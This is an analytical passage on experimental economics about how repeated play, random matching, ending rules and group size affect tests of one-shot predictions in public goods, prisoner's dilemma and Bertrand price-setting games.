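The Heidelberg markets had the same demand and costs as those in which Fonseca and colleagues tested chat, so we can compare the effects of longer play and communication for four firms. In the last 400 of 1,200 rounds without communication, the Heidelberg firms produced an average of 22.2 units each. The one-shot equilibrium was 19.8 units and full collusion about 12.4. In Fonseca and colleagues' markets, firms that knew how the market worked but couldn't talk produced 19.2 units over 24 rounds, while those that could also talk produced 12.0.

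## What repeated experiments can and cannot show about one-shot predictions

In Fonseca and Normann's silent markets with eight sellers, the selling price was 0 or 1 in 94 per cent of the rounds counted. Those are the one-shot equilibrium prices, but prices would have been just as low if all eight sellers had been playing grim trigger and one had undercut early on. So we can't infer from these prices what eight sellers would charge if they met only once.

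Experimenters repeat games because people need practice to understand them. But practicing with the same people gives players a shared history and leads them to expect more rounds, and the one-shot theory assumes there is neither. This problem affects any experiment that uses many rounds to test a theory of a single play.

High cooperation in fixed groups therefore doesn't refute the one-shot equilibrium prediction. The price of about 50 in Fonseca and Normann's pairs can be an equilibrium of the repeated game, even for sellers who care only about money.

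Low cooperation in late rounds doesn't confirm the theory either. A player might give nothing to earn the most, to retaliate, or out of disappointment. Goeree, Holt and Laury (2002), in *Private costs and public benefits*, quote angry comments from participants in an earlier repeated experiment, including a complaint that "everyone in the group was basically out for themselves". Someone who stops giving for that reason might give again in a different group, but their choice looks the same as self-interest in the data.

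### Reshuffling the groups

The usual remedy is random matching, which makes it harder to reward or punish a particular person later. How well it works depends on the sizes of the session and the groups.

Take a session of 24 people. In pairs, a player's next partner is equally likely to be any of the 23 others, so the chance of meeting the current partner again in the next round is 1/23, or about 4 per cent. In groups of four, a player has three current co-players, which leaves 20 people from other groups. The chance that all three of the next co-players come from those 20 is

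(20/23) × (19/22) × (18/21) = 0.64,

so the chance of meeting at least one current co-player again is 36 per cent. The table gives the same calculation for other group sizes.

| Group size | Meets a current co-player next round | Meets one at least once in the next nine rounds | Most rounds possible if no two people may meet twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 33% | 23 |
| 3 | 17% | 81% | 11 |
| 4 | 36% | 98% | 7 |
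| 8 | 95% | Almost 100% | 1 |

These figures somewhat overstate how familiar the new groups are. In groups of four, each new co-player has only a 13 per cent chance of having been in the old group, and players usually can't tell which ones were. Still, an experimenter who compares group sizes under random matching also changes how often players meet again. But repeat meetings can't explain why pairs charged the most in Dufwenberg and Gneezy's randomly matched markets, because pairs have the fewest repeat meetings.

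Perfect-stranger matching ensures that no two players meet twice, which limits the number of rounds. In a 24-person session with groups of four, each player meets three of the 23 others in every round, so the session can last at most seven rounds. With groups of eight, it can last only one, because the first round has only three groups and any new group of eight must include people who have already played together. Two rounds in groups of eight would require at least 64 people.

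Even then, a player's choices can come back to her indirectly. Suppose Ann defects against Bob in round one, Bob reacts by defecting against Carla in round two, and Carla meets Ann in round three. No two people have met twice, but Ann's first choice has affected how her third partner treats her. When people play in pairs, experimenters can prevent this by dividing the 24 people into two rows of 12 and shifting one row by one place each round. Reactions to Ann's choice then can't reach her later partners, but the schedule allows only 12 rounds.

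### How defection can spread among strangers

Ann's problem is the basis of a theory of cooperation among strangers. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) showed that a community can sustain cooperation even if its members change partners and each knows only what has happened to them.

Everyone starts by cooperating, and anyone who experiences a defection defects against every partner from then on. If Ann defects against Bob, he can't find her again to punish her, but he defects against Carla, who defects against her next partner, and so on until Ann's partners are defecting too. If Ann cares enough about later rounds, she loses more from that first defection than she gains.

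The threat works only if Bob is willing to carry it out. He might prefer to keep cooperating, because that slows the spread of defection and leaves more cooperators for him to meet. Kandori's equilibrium therefore needs payoffs under which Bob loses enough by not defecting. It also gets harder to sustain as the population grows, since defection takes longer to reach the person who started it.

Glenn Ellison extended the result in 1994. He first assumed that everyone sees the same random signal after each round and can use it to stop punishing and resume cooperating at the same time. Players who are patient enough can then sustain cooperation whatever the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma. Ellison then showed that they can do so without the signal, and that cooperation can survive occasional mistakes.

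Defection spreads faster in larger groups. Suppose one of 24 people defects, and everyone who sees a defection defects from then on. After two rounds, the average number of defectors, including the first, will be about four if people play in pairs and 13 if they play in groups of four.

Duffy and Xie (2016), in *Group size and cooperation among strangers*, calculated when the threat of contagion can deter defection in a population of 12 with a discount factor of 0.9. Each player earns 1 per round when everyone in the group cooperates, whatever the group's size. The threat can then deter defection as long as the immediate gain from defecting is no more than 0.70 in pairs, 0.82 in groups of four and 0.85 in groups of six. When players are patient enough, larger groups therefore make cooperation among strangers easier to sustain.

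They tested this with a gain of 0.5 and a continuation probability of 0.75, values at which contagion can support cooperation in groups of six but not in pairs. Each participant played with 11 computer players and knew that they followed the contagious strategy. Participants cooperated 36 per cent of the time in pairs and 80 per cent in groups of six (p = 0.006). In groups of six, cooperation rose to 87 per cent in the second half of the session, apparently because people had learned how quickly a defection led the computer players to defect against them.

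The experiment had only 22 participants, but the difference is large. It shows that people can respond to repeated-game incentives under random matching, and that these incentives can favor larger groups. It doesn't show that strangers normally cooperate for this reason, since the computers removed any doubt about what the other players would do. Duffy and Xie used computers because they expected that doubt to be worse in larger groups.

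The contagious equilibrium seems hard for human players to reach. Duffy and Xie cite a 2009 experiment by John Duffy and Jack Ochs in which people learned to cooperate in fixed pairs but not in anonymous random pairs. They also cite Gabriele Camera and Marco Casari, who found that strangers cooperated significantly more when they could monitor one another's choices.

Contagion can also lower cooperation for reasons unrelated to one-shot incentives. After a bad round, conditional cooperators may expect less from their next partners and so cooperate less themselves, without any strategic plan. With random matching, one person's defection can then reduce cooperation across the whole session, and more quickly in groups of four than in pairs. Average cooperation could therefore be lower in the larger groups even if people in both group sizes would behave the same way in a single play.

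### Doubt in a game with a known last round

Experimenters can also limit future play by announcing the number of rounds. In standard theory, as Horstmann notes, a known end generally rules out collusion. But Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that a little doubt about the other players can restore cooperation.

Suppose two players each earn 1 in a round when both cooperate and nothing when both defect. A player who cooperates against a defector loses 1. A selfish player believes the other is a "copier" with probability q and otherwise someone who always defects. A copier cooperates in the first round and then repeats their partner's last move.

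In a game of T rounds, the selfish player could defect throughout. Alternatively, they could cooperate until the last round, stopping early if the other defects. Against a copier, either plan allows one profitable defection, in the first round or in the last, but the second plan also earns 1 in each of the other T − 1 rounds. Against someone who always defects, the second plan costs 1. It pays at least as well on average if

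q(T − 1) ≥ 1 − q, that is, if q ≥ 1/T.

With ten rounds, a 10 per cent chance that the other player is a copier is enough. In the full argument, an even smaller chance is enough, because other selfish players have the same reason to act like copiers in the early rounds.

Group size also matters in this calculation. If everyone has to cooperate for anyone to benefit, as in Boczoń and colleagues' game, the chance that all the others are copiers must be at least 1/T for cooperation to be worthwhile in a game of T rounds. With ten rounds, each of the others must have a 46 per cent chance of being a copier in a group of four and a 72 per cent chance in a group of eight. A known last round therefore doesn't turn the earlier rounds into one-shot games, and the remaining reason to cooperate is stronger in small groups.

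Ambrus and Pathak apply a related idea to public goods games. They propose that experienced players in games of known length may be in an equilibrium where selfish players give early to keep others giving. If so, the familiar decline in giving can be explained without assuming that players are confused or fail to reason backwards.

### Whether the ending rule changes behavior

Anderson and colleagues compared known and random endings in public goods games. Besides the 15 groups with a random ending described earlier, 15 groups knew they would play six rounds and 15 knew they would play 11. The table shows how many of their five tokens players gave on average.

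| Rounds | Known end after 6 | Known end after 11 | Random end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 2.64 | 2.49 | 2.78 |
| 5 | 1.95 | 2.23 | 1.83 |
| 6 | 1.08 | 2.07 | 2.20 |
| 11 | – | 0.48 | 2.67 |

Round six gives the cleanest comparison. Both sets of groups with a known ending had played the game five times, but one set was about to stop and the other had five more rounds to play. The groups about to stop gave roughly half as much (p = 0.006). Differences in experience can't easily explain this gap, so players were evidently thinking about the future.

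The round 11 figure of 2.67 for the random ending comes from only three groups, and the groups that happened to last longest could also have been the most generous. Anderson and colleagues checked for this and found that the five groups that lasted at least seven rounds gave slightly less in the first three rounds than the others, but the difference was not significant. Over all rounds, groups with a random ending gave an average of 2.72 tokens, compared with 2.07 for those with a known ending (p = 0.023).

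Results from other public goods experiments are consistent for the end of the game but not for average giving. Anderson and colleagues report that a 2014 experiment by Tan and Wei compared games of ten fixed rounds with games that had a 90 per cent chance of continuing after each round. Giving dropped steeply towards the known end, but average giving didn't differ significantly between the two versions.

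Lugovskyy and colleagues had people play 15 supergames in groups of two or four, with new groups for each supergame. Each supergame either lasted exactly five rounds or had an 80 per cent chance of continuing after each round, which gives the same expected length. They found that the type of ending had no consistent effect on overall cooperation. As people gained experience, however, giving in the last round fell much further when they knew it was the last. In the groups of four closest to Anderson's design, average giving was higher with the random ending.

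The results for prisoner's dilemmas are also mixed. Pedro Dal Bó (2005) compared games of known length with randomly ending games of the same expected length. He used large sessions so that people could learn without their choices influencing how later partners treated them. People cooperated more when the ending was random. In 2012, Hans-Theo Normann and Brian Wallace found no significant difference in cooperation between known, unknown and random endings. A later survey by Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette concluded that random endings generally increase cooperation and that the effect grows with experience.

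Experience matters even when every game has a known end. Matthew Embrey, Guillaume Fréchette and Sevgi Yuksel (2018) combined earlier data on prisoner's dilemmas of this kind with a new experiment. They found that people learned to cooperate up to some round and then defect, and that with practice the first defection came earlier. Backward induction predicts this shift, but cooperation unravelled slowly. How much people cooperated at the start also depended on the payoffs and the length of the game, neither of which should matter under backward induction.

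The ending rule therefore changes behavior mostly near the end and among experienced players. Early rounds are nearly the same whether or not theory allows cooperation in them, so exact calculation about the repeated game probably explains little of the early cooperation. The last round is closer to a single play, but players have already seen how others behaved. A player who has watched others hold back for nine rounds may give less in round ten than they would give to strangers.

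### Fixed and random groups in price-setting

Price-setting experiments suggest that the prospect of meeting again matters for pairs of sellers but not for larger groups. In Orzen's experiment, keeping the same sellers together instead of rematching them, with other conditions unchanged, raised prices in markets with two sellers but not in markets with four.

The simple Bertrand game allows a rougher comparison. On a scale from the one-shot equilibrium (0) to the monopoly price (100), Dufwenberg and Gneezy's randomly matched pairs scored 26, and Fonseca and Normann's fixed pairs scored about 50. In groups of four, the randomly matched groups scored 8 and the fixed groups about 6. The experiments differed in length and in how they ended, and Fonseca and Normann's averages leave out the first five rounds, but the pattern is the same as Orzen's.

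The one-shot prediction is more credible for four sellers than for two. Four sellers end up near the equilibrium whether or not they stay together, so their low prices don't depend on punishing the same rivals. Randomly matched pairs stay well above the equilibrium, and the chance of meeting again seems too small to explain their higher prices. Some sellers may have been slow to undercut, or expected their rivals to be slow.

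In public goods games, random matching may do little more than add noise, as Palfrey and Prisbrey found in *Altruism, Reputation, and Noise in Linear Public Goods Experiments*. If people in the fixed groups had given mainly for the sake of reputation, giving should have fallen when random matching removed that motive.

### Group size in games played once

When people play only once and get no feedback, they have no earlier rounds to react to and no later rounds to plan for. Goeree and colleagues used this design so that people couldn't reward others, try to influence them or become frustrated with them. Thirty-two students made ten decisions on one sheet, and a die throw determined which one counted. For each decision, they divided 25 tokens between themselves and a group of two or four.

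The design also separated the contributor's own return from the return to each other member, two amounts that the MPCR normally combines. A token was worth 5 cents if kept. If contributed, it returned 2 or 4 cents to the contributor and a possibly different amount to each other member. The researchers could therefore increase the benefit to others without lowering the contributor's cost. This table compares group sizes at the same returns.

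| Return to contributor | Return to each other member | Tokens given in pairs | Tokens given in groups of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cents | 6 cents | 7.7 | 10.5 |
| 4 cents | 2 cents | 6.7 | 10.7 |
| 4 cents | 4 cents | 12.4 | 10.6 |
| 4 cents | 6 cents | 11.7 | 14.3 |

People gave significantly more in groups of four in three of the four comparisons. The exception is the standard public goods game, in which a token returns the same to everyone. In that game, groups of four gave slightly less than pairs at an MPCR of 0.8. This result is close to that of the first round of the Nottingham experiment, where pairs and groups of four gave similar amounts at an MPCR of 0.75.

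The same data allow a comparison in which the total benefit to others stays constant and only the number of people who share it changes.

| Return to contributor | Total return to others | Tokens given, one other person | Tokens given, three other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cents | 6 cents | 7.7 | 4.9 |
| 4 cents | 6 cents | 11.7 | 10.7 |
| 4 cents | 12 cents | 14.5 | 10.6 |

In all three cases, people gave less when three others shared the benefit. Larger groups can therefore discourage giving before anyone has seen a free rider or had reason to fear retaliation. Goeree and colleagues attribute the lower giving to people caring less about each extra cent when many people each receive a little than when one person receives a lot.

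The sheet with ten decisions also has a weakness, because participants could compare the games side by side. They changed 18 per cent of their choices before handing in the sheet. Seeing the group size vary from line to line may have suggested that it ought to matter. People who saw only one game might have paid less attention to group size.

Barcelo and Capraro (2015), in *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas*, avoided this by giving each person a single decision. They recruited participants online and excluded anyone who couldn't say which choices would earn the most for themselves and for the others. In a public goods game with an MPCR of 0.5, 62 people played in groups of four and 66 in groups of 40. Average giving was 39 per cent of the 10-cent endowment in the small groups and 69 per cent in the large ones (p = 0.0002). The share who gave nothing was 48 per cent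 in the small groups and 21 per cent in the large ones.

They also ran a prisoner's dilemma with two or 11 players. Cooperating cost 10 cents and produced 30 cents, which the other players shared equally. This time, 41 per cent cooperated in pairs and 26 per cent in groups of 11 (p = 0.04).

In the public goods game, the benefit of full cooperation grew with the group, from 20 cents per person in a group of four to $2 in a group of 40. In the prisoner's dilemma, full cooperation paid each person 30 cents at either size. Barcelo and Capraro conclude that adding people in itself reduces cooperation, but that a larger benefit can outweigh this effect. Goeree and colleagues' two comparisons point the same way, as do the repeated dilemmas from the 1970s in which larger groups cooperated less unless the benefit grew with the group.

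The stakes were very small, though, and the prisoner's dilemma result is close to the usual significance threshold. The one-shot evidence also isn't unanimous. Gächter and Marino Fages compared groups of three and nine and found no effect of group size. A tenfold increase in group size may have an effect that a threefold increase doesn't.

Barcelo and Capraro tried to explain both their results with a model in which people first imagine how the game would go if everyone acted as a team, and then allow for the chance that someone would leave the team. The model predicts the right direction in each game, but not the amounts. It predicts no giving in groups of four and 35 per cent in groups of 40, far below what people gave. In the prisoner's dilemma, it predicts that half of the players will cooperate in pairs and none in groups of 11.

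For the Bertrand game, the same model predicts that prices fall very steeply as sellers enter. Barcelo and Capraro point out that the experiments that seem to confirm this all used repeated play. There is therefore less one-shot evidence for the group-size effect in price-setting than for the one in public goods games, even though the price-setting effect is larger and more consistent.

### Equilibria with positive giving

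So far, "the one-shot prediction" in a public goods game has meant giving nothing. That is the equilibrium only if players care about nothing but their own earnings. If conditional cooperators want to match one another, there are also equilibria with positive giving. Wolff found that these equilibria predict one-shot choices better.

This is surprising because many researchers treat equilibrium as a long-run prediction, and people who play only once don't know one another's preferences. To test whether knowing them would help, Wolff had 152 students play a two-person game after seeing their partner's table. Each student could choose one of six amounts, so a random guess would be right one time in six.

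Where the tables implied an equilibrium, that equilibrium matched a student's exact choice 51 per cent of the time, while the prediction that everybody gives nothing was right 41 per cent of the time. Among students who answered consistently and expected others to do the same, the figures were 65 and 57 per cent. The improvement is real but modest, and a large share of students did give nothing.

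If these equilibria describe what people want, low giving in the last rounds of a repeated public goods game may show that players failed to reach or keep an equilibrium with more giving, perhaps because, as Wolff suggests, they never agreed on which one to aim for. This would reverse the usual reading, which is that the players had finally found the equilibrium.

That explanation is tentative, because Wolff predicted only one-shot choices and didn't test how well the same equilibria predict choices over many rounds. It also assumes that the tables measure preferences. If many people fill them in as they do because they misunderstand the payoffs, as Burton-Chellew and Guérin argue, the equilibria might predict choices well only because people make the same mistakes in both tasks.

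### Where learning ends

The strongest defence of repeated experiments is that an equilibrium may describe how people play once they have learned the game. A player's first choice is weak evidence about the theory if the player hasn't understood the game. On this view, the late rounds are the proper test, and high contributions in the first few rounds mostly reflect inexperience.

Some of the evidence supports this. Boczoń and colleagues' theory fit later rounds better than first-round choices. They argue that continuing cooperation matters more for applications than first-round choices do, because firms can keep trying to raise prices without ever succeeding. Lugovskyy and colleagues found a growing last-round drop, which also suggests that people gradually learn what a known ending implies.

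Practice in a fixed group teaches people about the repeated game, whose equilibria can be far from the one-shot equilibrium. In the experiments with 1,200 rounds, many pairs moved past the one-shot equilibrium and toward collusion as they practiced longer. Players can also learn that their particular group won't cooperate, which is a fact about the group rather than the game. The restart effect suggests that something like this happens.

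The defence is also weaker for games like the public goods game, where the most profitable choice doesn't depend on what the others do. Before they played, Barcelo and Capraro's participants had all identified the choice that would earn them the most, and those in groups of 40 still gave more than two thirds of their money. More practice might have changed their behavior, but not by correcting a misunderstanding of their own payoffs.

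A seller in a Bertrand game has more to learn. Even a seller who understands the game perfectly may start with a high price if the others seem likely to do the same. The equilibrium price of 1 is a good choice only once a seller expects the others to ask almost nothing, and sellers may need several rounds of undercutting before they expect that. A fair test in price-setting therefore needs to include practice, but the practice should be a series of single plays, each with new people.

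Such a test is practical in pairs, where 24 people can play 12 rounds without any choice later affecting the person who made it. Larger groups quickly require too many participants. Even the weaker condition that no two sellers meet twice requires at least 16 people for two rounds in groups of four, and a price war among beginners may last more than two rounds.
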